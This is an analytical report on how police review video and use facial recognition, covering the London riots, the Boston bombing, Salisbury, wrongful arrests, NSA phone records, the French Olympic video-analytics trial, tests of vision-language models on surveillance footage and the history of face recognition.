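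Police arrested nearly 5,000 people and charged 3,140, of whom 82% were convicted, according to Security Buyer's *Conference report*. There were about 64 hours of footage for each person charged, which would take one person eight working days to watch once. A force could not put that much time into every shoplifting case, but it would not be unreasonable for a serious burglary or an arson.

After police found a suspect's face in the footage, someone still had to recognise it. The force circulated pictures to its own officers and the media. One constable, Gary Collins, identified 180 rioters, helped by 11 years on the beat. Lyle also said that identifications rose by 500% in a pilot that put one officer in charge of viewing and identification. This is the force's own figure and has no baseline, but it suggests that many cases were waiting for someone to recognise a face.

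Facial recognition was largely unsuccessful at identifying the London rioters, according to *A Case Study on Unconstrained Facial Recognition Using the Boston Marathon Bombings* (Klontz and Jain, 2013). Police in Vancouver, Canada, also relied on people after a riot in June 2011. A team of 52 analysts reviewed over 5,000 hours of video, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2013). That is only about 12 working days of video each. Police then put suspects' faces on a website and asked the public for names. By May 2013, they had charged 221 people.

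### The Boston Marathon bombing

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on the afternoon of 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring more than 260. By about 6pm, the FBI had a surveillance recording from a restaurant that showed the second blast. *Boston Bombing Day 1* (Ross, 2016) reports that dozens of agents and technicians watched it over and over that night, but none of them could spot the bomber. They knew exactly when and where to look, which usually makes footage easy to search, but the pavement was packed and many of the people walking past had backpacks.

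Investigators looked for anyone behaving differently from the rest of the crowd. One agent watched the same segment 400 times, according to the Daily Herald's *How and why they ID’d Boston bombing suspects*. By Wednesday morning, analysts had found a young man in a white cap dropping a backpack outside the restaurant and walking away, according to a Boston Globe account quoted in emptywheel's *Facebook a Better Spook than Ray Kelly* (2013). Jeff Bauman, who lost both legs in the first explosion, had told agents about a man in a black cap who put a bag down next to him. Police now had pictures of two suspects but did not know their names.

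The FBI published the pictures at 5pm on Thursday. According to Harold Shaw, an FBI official quoted in Code and Dagger's *10,000 Tips in 24 Hours*, the bureau received 10,000 tips, 10,000 videos and 113,000 images over the next 24 hours, and had 150 agents and analysts ready to sort them. Shaw's account is probably second-hand, since the Combating Terrorism Center says he was working in New York until 2013.

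One caller, the suspects' aunt, named them as Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev but did not say where they were. Officers caught up with the brothers after a carjacking, and Tamerlan died after a shootout. Police confirmed his identity from fingerprints. The next evening, a local man noticed blood on his boat and found Dzhokhar.

Publishing the pictures was risky. Less than six hours later, the brothers shot dead a university police officer. Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, accepted that the release might have pushed them to act, but he believed that it had prevented further attacks. If police had been able to name the brothers privately, they might not have needed to publish the pictures. They might also have spent less effort watching the wrong people. Ross reports that more than a dozen possible suspects were under round-the-clock surveillance during the investigation, and none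 was a bomber.

### Could software have named the Boston bombers?

Davis said that facial recognition had found nothing, although government databases held photos of both brothers. Klontz and Jain, computer scientists at Michigan State University, tested whether commercial software could have done better. They took five face pictures from the images the FBI had published, two of Tamerlan and three of Dzhokhar. They added three other photos of each brother to a million police mugshots from Florida, and had three programs rank all the photos by similarity to each of the five pictures.

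An analyst might look through the first 20 or 50 faces on such a list, but not the first 12,000. The best of the three programs, made by the Japanese company NEC, gave these results:

| Search | Dzhokhar's graduation photo | Photo of Dzhokhar that the FBI later released | Best-ranked photo of Tamerlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photos, best single picture | 1st | 213th | 12,446th |
| Only men of similar age and race, best single picture | 1st | 19th | 1,746th |
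| Only men of similar age and race, pictures combined | 2nd | 15th | 6,591st |

The software had little chance of identifying Tamerlan, who was wearing sunglasses. It did much better with Dzhokhar, especially when the researchers limited the search by sex, race and age. But the photo that ranked first was from Facebook, and his head happened to be at a similar angle in it. A police search would not normally have included that photo. A larger database would also have pushed the correct photos further down the list. The other two programs never ranked a photo of him higher than 139th in a search of the full database.

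Klontz and Jain called the investigation a missed opportunity for facial recognition and counted 88 hours in which it could have helped. That count is too high because it starts with the explosions, and investigators seem to have had no face to search for until Wednesday. They then had about a day and a half before the FBI published the pictures. With the right photo in the database, a search might have produced Dzhokhar's name in that time, and his name would have led to his brother. An analyst would still have had to pick him out of a list of similar faces, which is hard even for passport officers.

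### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England. Someone had put a nerve agent on his front door. Detectives tried to identify every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle that had passed through the area at the relevant times. After three months, they had viewed over 4,000 hours of footage and assessed 14,000 vehicles and 2,500 pedestrians, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Update 22 November*.

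Prosecutors announced charges against two Russians in September. In a statement published by the United Nations (2018), the prime minister told Parliament that about 250 detectives had by then gone through more than 11,000 hours of footage. Police Professional's *Emergency services praised on anniversary of Salisbury poisoning* says only that they had collected that much. Split evenly, watching all of it at normal speed would take each detective less than six eight-hour shifts. Identifying everyone in the footage probably took far longer.

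Accounts differ on how police found the two men. *A London hotel room, counterfeit perfume and 11,000 hours of CCTV footage* (Sengupta, 2018) reports that investigators checked airline passenger lists for people who had come from Russia for unusually short visits, then used footage to trace them. A Telegraph report carried by the NZ Herald also says that flight records produced names. But a source quoted in *Suspected Novichok attackers identified by police* (Hudson, 2018) says police found the suspects on camera first, then checked them against records of people entering the country. *ACSO Neil Basu* (Basu, 2018), the official statement by the senior officer for counter-terrorism, does not settle which came first.

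If the passenger lists came first, detectives needed the footage only to test a short list of names, which is much easier than finding two strangers among thousands of people. Either way, they needed both sources. Basu's statement does show that police tested the men's London hotel room for nerve agent on 4 May, so they had probably settled on the two men within two months and spent much of the remaining time building the case.

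The names on the passports, Petrov and Boshirov, were false. The Dawn Sturgess Inquiry, which examined the death of a woman poisoned by the discarded nerve agent, established the men's real names from visa applications, passports, money transfers and photographs, including one from the honours board of a Russian military school. A police commander told the inquiry that reporting by Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, had also helped, according to BBC News' *Novichok attack suspects gave revealing TV interview*.

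The footage was most useful for reconstructing the men's movements. Phone records could not place them in Salisbury because their phones did not connect to the network there, but cameras recorded them near Skripal's street at noon on the day of the attack and walking back towards the city centre 16 minutes later. The inquiry inferred that they could have visited the house in between. Some footage had disappeared before detectives could examine it, but the inquiry considered the rest ample. Neither man has stood trial, since both returned to Russia on the evening of the attack.

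### Searching a database for a face

In Boston and after the riots, police had clear enough pictures of many suspects but spent days or months trying to name them. A retrospective face search can now take minutes if the suspect's photo is in the database.

In Britain, facial recognition software searches more than 16.5 million facial records on the Police National Database and lists the most similar faces for an operator to check. POST reports that police in England and Wales ran 252,798 of these searches in 2024, but it does not report how many produced a correct name. New York's police department has published fuller figures for 2019, when its facial recognition unit received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches. About three quarters of requests produced no lead, and a possible match may still be wrong.

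The main danger is that the software can list similar faces even when the offender is not in the database, so the top candidate may be an innocent lookalike. A larger database is more likely to include the offender but also contains more lookalikes. POST reports that British forces have searched the passport database, which has images of over 45 million people. This could help police identify first-time offenders, but it also exposes people who have never been arrested to false matches.

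In 2025, tests of an algorithm that British police commonly use for these searches found more false positives for Black and Asian faces. POST reports that the highest rate was 9.9%, for Black women at a threshold of 0.8. A false positive leads to a wrongful arrest only if the people checking it also mistake the match for a correct one.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's cameras to an old driving licence photo of him. Police then showed a set of photos, including his, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody. Her choice rested on the same video as the software's match, so it was not independent evidence.

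Even a real eyewitness may not provide an independent check, because software that searches millions of photos is designed to find someone who looks like the offender, and a witness shown that person's photo may well pick it too. In 2023, a carjacking victim in Detroit picked out Porcha Woodruff after a face search had suggested her. Police arrested her although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. In New York in 2025, a victim picked out Trevis Williams after another search. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone records placed him miles away.

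Detroit changed its rules in 2024 as part of a settlement with Robert Williams. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed directly by a photo line-up. They also need other evidence linking the person to the crime.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that such evidence was often missing. Its reporters examined 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The Post also reviewed eight known wrongful arrests and found that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of the suspects before they were arrested. Police had the capacity to make these checks, most of which would have taken a few hours at most, but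 detectives seem to have skipped them because they trusted the match.

Britain's two-person check does not rule out mistakes either. POST reports that face search technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these eight cases. Eight is a minimum, because a suspect may never learn that police used a face search. Most departments do not publish how many arrests follow these searches. Police also arrested innocent people because of mistaken witnesses long before they had this software.

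### Bulk phone records

In bulk collection, unlike in most of these investigations, the government gathers records about almost everyone before it knows whom it is looking for, then searches them when a suspect emerges. The best evidence on what bulk collection achieves comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency whose members could read classified case files.

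After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst started with a number linked to terrorism and could look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated that if every number had 75 new contacts, the three steps would reach 75, then 5,625, then more than 420,000 numbers. No agency could investigate them all, so analysts had to choose which links to follow.

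The Board examined 12 cases in which the government said the programme had contributed to a success. It found that the records had made no concrete difference to the outcome of any case involving a threat to the United States. In one case in seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but had no part in planning an attack. The Board thought that the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

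Intelligence officials replied that counting plots missed much of the programme's value, because investigators could also use the records to rule out leads. If a search shows that a suspect overseas has no contacts in the United States, the FBI can assign its agents to other work. This argument is reasonable, especially if agents are scarce, and the Board accepted that it had some merit. But three of the Board's five members doubted that saving effort in cases with no domestic threat could justify collecting everyone's records, and they recommended ending the programme. The other two disagreed.

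The value of ruling out leads also depends on how complete the records are. Officials told the Washington Post in 2014 that the NSA was collecting less than 30% of American call records, partly because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones. A search that found no contacts was therefore weak evidence that there were none.

In 2015, Congress replaced the programme with one in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two steps of an approved number. The Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program Under the USA Freedom Act* (2020) puts the cost at about $100 million over four years. The new programme produced 15 intelligence reports, at about $6.7 million each. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led agents to check a person and take no further action, and officials had defended using the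 records to rule people out in this way. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

If that investigation had prevented an attack, $100 million might have been a good price, and four years is a short time in which to judge a system meant for rare events. But more analysts would probably not have improved the results much, because the FBI had already obtained the information in 13 of the 15 reports through its other work. The NSA also had trouble keeping the system within the law. In 2018 it deleted three years of records because it should never have received some of them, and it shut the system down the following year.

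## Tests of software that watches or searches video

After the London riots, police went through 200,000 hours of video by eye. Software can now do some of that first viewing, either by analysing live video and raising alerts or by searching stored footage once police know about a crime. Both uses rely on much of the same technology, but an error rate that makes a live system unusable may be acceptable in a search.

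### How software raises a live alert

A typical live system starts with a detector, which draws a box around every object it has been trained to recognise, such as a person, a car or a bag. A tracker then links the boxes from one picture to the next, so that a man walking past a shop counts as one man, not hundreds. The software checks the result against a rule set by staff, such as "a person inside this part of the picture" or "a bag with nobody beside it for a minute". When something fits the rule, the operator gets a message naming the camera and the event. Some software instead learns to recognise an event, such as a fall, from labelled clips.

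### How software searches stored video

For an object search, the software runs the detector and tracker over the stored video once and records each object's type, colour, direction and time in an index. A detective can then filter the index for an adult in a blue coat with a backpack, heading north between 9.30 and 10pm, and look through the pictures that come back.

Police in and around Kortrijk, in Belgium, have used a system of this kind from the company BriefCam since 2019, according to a comparison of countries published by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group. Officers can find someone who ran off wearing a blue coat and a backpack, then follow that person's route through other cameras. They can only search for features in the index, so a limp or a torn sleeve may not help.

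Newer systems accept a description in ordinary words. Many build on CLIP, a model that, as *Cerberus* (2025) explains, turns pictures and text separately into lists of numbers that can be compared. The usual measure is:

similarity = (q · v) ÷ (length of q × length of v)

Here q is the list for the detective's words and v is the list for a picture. The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, as they should if the words describe the picture well. The software can calculate v for every picture in advance, so for a new search it only has to calculate q and make many quick comparisons. It then returns the clips with the highest scores.

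A vision-language model takes a picture and a question together and writes an answer. It can answer harder questions, such as whether a man is holding a phone or a knife, but it must process the picture again for each new question. *Cerberus* reports that ordinary detectors handle ten frames in under half a second, while vision-language models are too slow and need too much memory to be practical on their own in real time. One solution is a cascade, in which a quick filter discards most of the video and the slower model examines the rest.

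### Why a false alert costs more in live use

Suppose a video search and a live alert system each produce 500 wrong results. A detective can dismiss a thumbnail in about two seconds, so checking all 500 search results takes about 17 minutes, and the detective can choose when to do it. A live operator might need 30 seconds to bring up each camera and work out what is happening, or more than four hours in total. If one alert in 20 also sends out two officers for 15 minutes, the force loses another 12.5 officer hours, and the officers will stop some people who have done nothing wrong.

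Missed events are also easier to correct in a search than in live monitoring. A detective can change the description, widen the time window or watch the video. A live operator who gets no alert has no reason to look, so the event passes unnoticed. It makes sense to set a lower threshold for searches than for live alerts. The main danger in a search is that a detective treats a lack of results as proof that the suspect was never there.

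### The French Olympic trial

A French law passed in May 2023 allowed a trial of software that analyses camera images live at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. One reason for the trial was the volume of video. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. The official evaluation of the trial is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

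From April to December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events, with about 800 cameras in some 70 places. Between them, they tested its detection of eight kinds of situation: people or vehicles in a forbidden area, movement in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, firearms, fires and people on the ground after a fall. It did not identify anyone. Nearly all the tests used software from Wintics, while Cannes used a product from Videtics.

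The figures below come from the users' own counts. "Confirmed" means that the event the software was set to find had really happened.

| User and period | Event | Alerts | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Dense crowd | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| SNCF, 56 days | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 74% |
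| SNCF, 56 days | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Dense crowd | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% |

Intrusion is fairly easy to define because staff can draw the forbidden area on the picture. Many of the errors occurred because the camera flattens the scene, so a passenger standing on a platform can appear to be over the tracks. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site outside Paris, moving branches, animals and insects set off alerts.

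Abandoned bags are harder to detect because the software has to work out who owns them. The owner may be standing just outside the picture, or a stranger may stop beside a bag that has been left. The software also raised alerts for benches, bins, puddles and people sitting still, including homeless people. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false. Another 81 correctly picked out objects such as buckets and cleaning machines that nobody needed to investigate, and the remaining 21 (8%) were useful.

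The software performed worst at detecting falls. The Paris police tested this function during setup, found that it reacted to any object about the size of a person, and did not use it in operation. In Cannes, the software classified a pavement as a person on the ground. It also raised fire alerts for car lights and illuminated signs.

The good results for crowds call for some caution because users often set the density threshold high, for instance at more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, to avoid disturbing operators. This reduces false alerts but may also make the software miss dangerous crowds. Users rarely had people watch the same footage to count what the software missed, so the number is unknown. SNCF checked its incident reports afterwards and found no missed event of the kinds it was looking for on the cameras concerned.

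### How much work the alerts created

During the Olympics, RATP ran the software on up to 300 cameras at a time and received about 100 alerts a day. A handful of people can easily check 100 alerts a day but could not have watched 300 screens. SNCF averaged 28 alerts a day and needed no extra video operators for the trial. The software let both operators monitor far more cameras with similar staffing, which is good evidence that review capacity need not limit live monitoring.

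At the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, an average of one every 30 seconds, day and night. One municipal police officer per shift had to deal with them. Officers processed 25,639 alerts, or about 82 an hour, and almost a third of the total went unprocessed. None of the processed alerts required anyone to go to the scene.

Cannes had several hundred times as many alerts per camera as RATP. It used a different company's software and had only four days to set it up. Later events in Cannes went better after staff chose cameras mounted lower, raised the thresholds and worked more closely with the supplier. The amount of work a system creates for staff therefore depends heavily on how they set it up, and is hard to predict from the number of cameras.

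### What the alerts led to

Very few alerts led to an intervention. RATP staff passed only 14 of their 2,085 Olympic alerts to the security control room. SNCF recorded seven interventions, four during the Games, and the Paris police recorded one. In Cannes, officers responded to a weapon alert at the Christmas market and found a blunt sword won at a fairground stall.

The Comité d'évaluation called the software's operational value limited but real. The numbers were low partly because the Olympics had exceptional numbers of police, who could see most problems for themselves. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it covered a large uninhabited area that had no permanent patrol but that officers could reach quickly by bicycle. RATP reportedly halved its response time after an alert.

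SNCF's choice of stations shows that the software was worth using only where staff were too few to see everything but close enough to respond. The railway did not use it near the Stade de France, because those stations already had plenty of officers. It also left out stations where nobody could arrive in time, since an alert about someone crossing the tracks is useless if the nearest guard is several minutes away.

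The trial had cost about €886,000 by January 2025. SNCF's share was about €238,000, or €34,000 per intervention. This measure is harsh because it includes the cost of setting up short deployments and leaves out checks that ruled out a danger. A permanent system would spread the set-up cost over years, but most of those years would have no Olympics and so might have fewer incidents that justified an alert.

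### The trial's legal status

The trial was due to end in March 2025 and now runs until the end of 2030. Parliament first tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council rejected this in April 2025 because the extension was unrelated to the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025). A later law extended the trial to 2027. Parliament then passed a broad public-order law, RIPOST, and the Council upheld most of it on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026).

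La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), which opposes the law, reports that article 50 contains the extension to 2030. The article also allows the software around public buildings and places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time, renewable while the threat lasts. The interior minister will decide which places qualify. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government gave a tourist site as an example.

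An inquiry by the French Senate found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the trial permanent or abandoning it. Extending the trial would help only if the next evaluation counts events the software missed and includes ordinary weeks with normal staffing.

French cities are not free to use such software outside the trial. In *Nice*, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that existing law did not permit the city to automatically analyse camera images from school entrances.

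### Tests of models that answer questions about video

The French software could only find events that its suppliers had prepared it for. The committee expected newer systems, which combine language models with vision-language models, to perform very well but to be difficult to regulate. Staff can ask a vision-language model about a new kind of event just by writing a different question.

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 950 videos, about 34 hours of footage, covering 13 kinds of crime and incident. The videos came from UCF-Crime, an older but still widely used collection. The software took one frame per second and sent it to the model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the frame showed a fight. A "yes" marked the frame for a person to check. The researchers also tried vaguer and more roundabout versions of each question.

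The most reliable model flagged something in just over 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%. Two of the researchers work for CY4GATE, an Italian surveillance company, so these figures come partly from a vendor. If they are right, the model would reduce the 34 hours to about five. But it flagged nothing in roughly a third of the videos, and a detective would have to watch such a video anyway or risk missing the crime.

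Even the 66% may be too high. The collection's labels give the crime in each video but not when it happens, so a model can get credit for flagging the wrong moment. The average video lasts about two minutes, or 128 frames, so a program that flagged one frame in seven at random would flag something in practically every video. Cavasin and colleagues present their scores as a guide to which model is most useful, not as a measure of accuracy on each frame. They also checked 5,909 frames by hand, and ranking the models by their false positive rates on those frames gave the same order as the scores.

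Each question also helped the models by naming the type of crime in the video. That is reasonable for a detective who knows what was reported, but a live system would have to look for all 13 types at once, with 13 chances of a false alert on every frame, or use one broad question. The basic prompt in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) asks whether a video shows "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior". People would disagree about what fits that description, so a high rate of false alerts would not be surprising.

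In other ways, the test probably understates what is now possible. All four models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and some were several years old. They also processed each frame separately, and a single frame often can't show whether a man is taking a phone or being handed one. Larger, newer models that can follow a whole clip should do better.

To find out how much staff time the software saves, researchers would have to give similar cases to detectives with and without it, time all their work and count what each group missed. The percentage of video skipped is a much weaker measure because it leaves out the time spent writing searches, checking results and watching the original footage when the results look doubtful.

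### What it costs to search by computer

For a model that looks at separate frames, the computing cost can be estimated as:

cost per camera hour = frames per second × seconds of processing per frame × hourly price of the processor

If the model examined one frame per second, took half a second over each, and ran on a processor that cost €2 an hour, searching an hour of video from one camera would cost €1. These values are hypothetical, and the cost would rise in proportion to the number of questions the detective asked. At that price, searching half an hour of video from the cameras around the high-street robbery would cost 50 cents. Searching a full day of video from all 500 cameras in the earlier example would cost €12,000. Staff would need 3,000 hours to watch the same video at four times normal speed.

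Choosing frames more carefully can make this search much cheaper. Cavasin and colleagues describe a system, CPVAD, that divides a video into scenes and then examines selected clips. On one collection of violent videos, it cut the number of questions put to the model from 146,449 to 5,340. A similar 27-fold reduction would lower the cost of the day's search to about €440. Police would not spend that on every stolen phone, but it would be a small expense in a murder investigation.

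Computing is only part of what police pay. If SNCF ran all 300 of its software licences for the trial's 56 days, on the schedule it kept during the Games, its €238,000 cost comes to about 70 cents per camera hour. It probably ran fewer at some events, which would make the true figure higher. An operator paid €20 an hour to watch nine screens costs about €2.20 per camera hour.

### What remains when viewing is cheap

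If software can do the first viewing for a few euros, the shortage of people to watch video may largely disappear. London's police seem to be counting on something like this. SC Media reported in June 2026 that the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, plans to use AI more to analyse camera footage despite a tight budget.

The objection is strongest for footage that police can already access and for targets that are easy to describe. SNCF connects 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region to central data centres, so software could search all their footage without anyone having to collect it. After a street robbery, though, the best footage may be on recorders in three shops, and a detective still has to collect it.

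Faster viewing should also let police review footage for cases they now skip, including minor thefts and crimes that could have happened at any time over a long period. If the earlier estimate for British railways is any guide, this would raise the share of crimes solved by a few percentage points at most.

Someone then has to verify what the software finds. It takes seconds to see that a clip shows a man in a blue coat, but much longer to establish that he is the robber. Preparing the clip for court takes longer still. In the British murder investigation that allowed an hour to view and log each minute of footage, a search that returned twelve relevant two-minute clips would have created 24 hours of work. Software could help draft the log, but an officer who may have to defend it in court would need to check it against the video.

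In England and Wales, investigators have to follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect as well as towards one, and prosecutors have to disclose to the defence material that might undermine their case. A software search for a man in a blue coat won't return the man in a grey coat who ran from the same doorway a minute later. The defence may want to know what the detective typed, which version of the software produced the results, and what was in the footage that nobody watched. Police would need to keep records of the search and the original video. In a serious case, somebody may still have to watch the most important hours in full.

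Finally, officers have to act on the results. Suppose a search tool identifies ten more shoplifters a week, and the arrest, interview and case file take eight hours per suspect. The force would then need 80 more officer hours a week, or about two full-time officers.

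## Facial recognition: from the first programs of the 1960s to live street cameras

The software at the Paris Olympics could find a dense crowd or an abandoned bag, but it did not identify anyone. Researchers have been trying to make computers identify people by their faces since the 1960s. A London council connected facial recognition software to street cameras in 1998, long before the technology relied on neural networks.

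### From hand measurements to eigenfaces

Woodrow Bledsoe, Helen Chan and Charles Bisson wrote the first facial recognition programs in 1964 and 1965 at Panoramic Research, a small Californian company, with money from an American intelligence agency. An operator used an electronic pen to mark points such as the pupils and the corners of the mouth on each photograph. The computer calculated 20 distances between the points, corrected them for the tilt and turn of the head, and looked for the most similar set in its file. An operator could mark about 40 photographs an hour, so entering a police file of 10,000 mugshots would have taken 250 hours. The search itself was fast. *The Secret History of Facial Recognition* (Raviv, 2020) describes a 1967 test in which the quickest person took six hours to match 100 faces, while the computer did a similar task in about three minutes.

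In 1973 Takeo Kanade, a doctoral student at Kyoto University, wrote a program that found the eyes, nose, mouth and chin in a digitised photograph and took measurements from them, without a person marking the features by hand. He tested it on two photographs each of 20 people, and it correctly matched the photographs of 15 of them.

These programs failed if they misplaced a few points. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, used the whole picture instead. A photograph 256 pixels square is a list of 65,536 brightness values, but faces are so alike that a handful of numbers can describe most of the variation. The method averages many photographs, then calculates the patterns of light and dark in which faces differ most from that average. Those patterns are the eigenfaces, and any face is roughly:

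face ≈ average face + w₁ × eigenface₁ + w₂ × eigenface₂ + …

The weights w describe the person, and the program compares two faces by the distance between their weights. In a test on 16 people, it was right about 96% of the time when only the lighting varied, but 64% when the size of the head varied. When a face moves closer to the camera, the brightness changes at almost every point in the picture, so the weights change even though the person is the same.

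The US Department of Defense then paid for FERET, a project that collected more than 14,000 photographs of about 1,200 people and let researchers compare rival programs on the same pictures. In tests in 1996 and 1997, the best programs picked the right person about 95% of the time when both photographs came from the same day. The best program was right only about half the time when the photographs were taken more than a year apart, and many photographs on police watchlists are older than that.

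### Newham, Tampa and Mainz

In October 1998, the council in Newham, east London, linked facial recognition software to its street cameras and gave it photographs of known local offenders. Council officials credited the system with a fall in crime of about a third, but Meek (2002) reported in the *Guardian* that it had never picked out a listed offender on the street. Publicity might have deterred some robbers who didn't know how badly the software worked. The council was also expanding its ordinary cameras, so the fall in crime is poor evidence that facial recognition worked. The scheme later faded out, apparently without a proper evaluation.

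Police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl in January 2001. The software flagged 19 people as possible matches, mostly for petty offences, and police arrested none of them. That summer, the force installed similar software in Ybor City, a nightlife district. *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes police logs obtained for four days in July. They contained 14 matches, all wrong, and some paired a man with a woman. Police formally dropped the system in August 2003, after two years without an arrest or a correct identification.

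The best of the early trials took place at the main railway station in Mainz, Germany, from October 2006 to January 2007. The federal criminal police recruited 200 commuters as stand-ins for wanted people and tested whether three systems could recognise them as they passed through. The systems recognised up to 60% of the commuters in good light, but only 10% to 20% in the dark. The police had set the false alert rate at 0.1% of faces, or about 23 a day among some 23,000 passers-by. They concluded that the technology was not ready for use in searches.

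More staff would not have made any of these projects succeed. One person could check 23 alerts in well under an hour, but reviewers see only the matches that the software flags, so they cannot correct for the ones it misses.

### What neural networks changed

Software improved a great deal even before neural networks. In American government tests, later run by the standards institute NIST, the best program failed to recognise 79% of genuine pairs in 1993, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006, with wrong matches limited to one in 1,000 comparisons. These tests used posed, well-lit photographs. Recognising people on the street was much harder, and in 2006 the systems in Mainz missed at least 40% of people in good light.

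A neural network learns from examples which differences between pictures to ignore. One common training method gives it two pictures of the same person, a and p, and one of somebody else, n. It adjusts the network until:

distance(a, p) + margin < distance(a, n)

After a huge number of these comparisons, the network can turn a face into a short list of numbers that changes little with light, angle or expression. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used 128 numbers per face and trained on more than 100 million pictures. The last step is to measure the distance between two lists, much as Turk and Pentland did.

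NIST found in 2018 that the best program failed in about 0.2% of searches of a photograph database, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. Most of the improvement came after 2014, and NIST attributed it to neural networks.

British tests of database searches give similar results. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) covers two programs that the National Physical Laboratory evaluated. Police use one, from Cognitec, to search the Police National Database, and the government intends to use the other, from Idemia, in a new national service. According to Policing Insight, the laboratory's data show that 99% of searches return the right identity. False positives in these searches are more common for some ethnic groups than for others, as the figures for Black women showed.

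### Why one program scored both 89% and 51%

Live cameras still do worse than database searches, and how much worse depends on the test. Essex Police use software from the Israeli company Corsight with a threshold of 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. In the National Physical Laboratory test described earlier, the software recognised 89% of the watchlisted people who passed. University of Cambridge researchers put the figure at 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

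The laboratory replayed video that police had recorded in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The days were sunny, two cameras covered the pavement, and the watchlist photographs were custody-style pictures taken on the same day as the walks. Staff asked the volunteers to walk normally but not to look down at their phones. The Cambridge team sent 188 actors past police vans during real deployments in Chelmsford in February 2025. Worse light, poorer camera positions or faces hidden by other pedestrians could have lowered the hit rate there. Conditions matter, since the laboratory's results ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

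The threshold can't explain the gap, because lowering it from 55 to 45 in the laboratory's test raised the hit rate by less than five points. Nobody seems to have found the full explanation. The *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of ecda, a data partnership of Essex public bodies, advise the police to bring the two research teams together and ask why their results differ.

Some evidence from Essex fits the lower figure. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the force's deployments, describes a day in Southend in October 2024 when the software raised five alerts, one of them false. Staff later replayed the video with the threshold at 40, and the software flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist. On that count, the live system had found four wanted people and missed four. A single day proves little, and the replay may have missed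 others.

Which of the two hit rates is correct makes a large difference to police. An afternoon with few alerts means that few wanted people came by if the true rate is 89%, but at 51% the system missed about half of those who did. In that case, better lighting or a better camera angle would find more of them than extra staff at the screens.

The false alert rates differ too, and the force's is lower. Essex scanned 2,586,230 faces in its first 76 deployments, with about 2,000 people on an average watchlist. The laboratory's estimates imply about 50 false alerts at that volume, but the force recorded four. None of the three volunteers behind that rough estimate was white, whereas most people in Essex are, so the test may have used a harder mix of faces. Cameras that capture fewer usable faces would also produce fewer alerts, both true and false.

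Two of the four false alerts came from poor watchlist pictures, one of them a thumbnail, and Corsight has since changed the software to reject such images. A third scored 55.19, just over the threshold. The fourth involved a side view of a missing child and scored 75.46, although laboratory testing had produced no false alerts above 61. A high threshold therefore does not guarantee a correct match outside a test.

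### Differences by ethnicity and sex

The Cambridge researchers found that the software recognised men more often than women and Black people more often than white people. Jennings puts the racial gap at about ten more correct identifications per 100 people. The National Physical Laboratory also found a higher hit rate for Black men (94%) than for white men (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the software recognises both groups equally well, and two studies with the same pattern are better evidence of a real difference than either alone.

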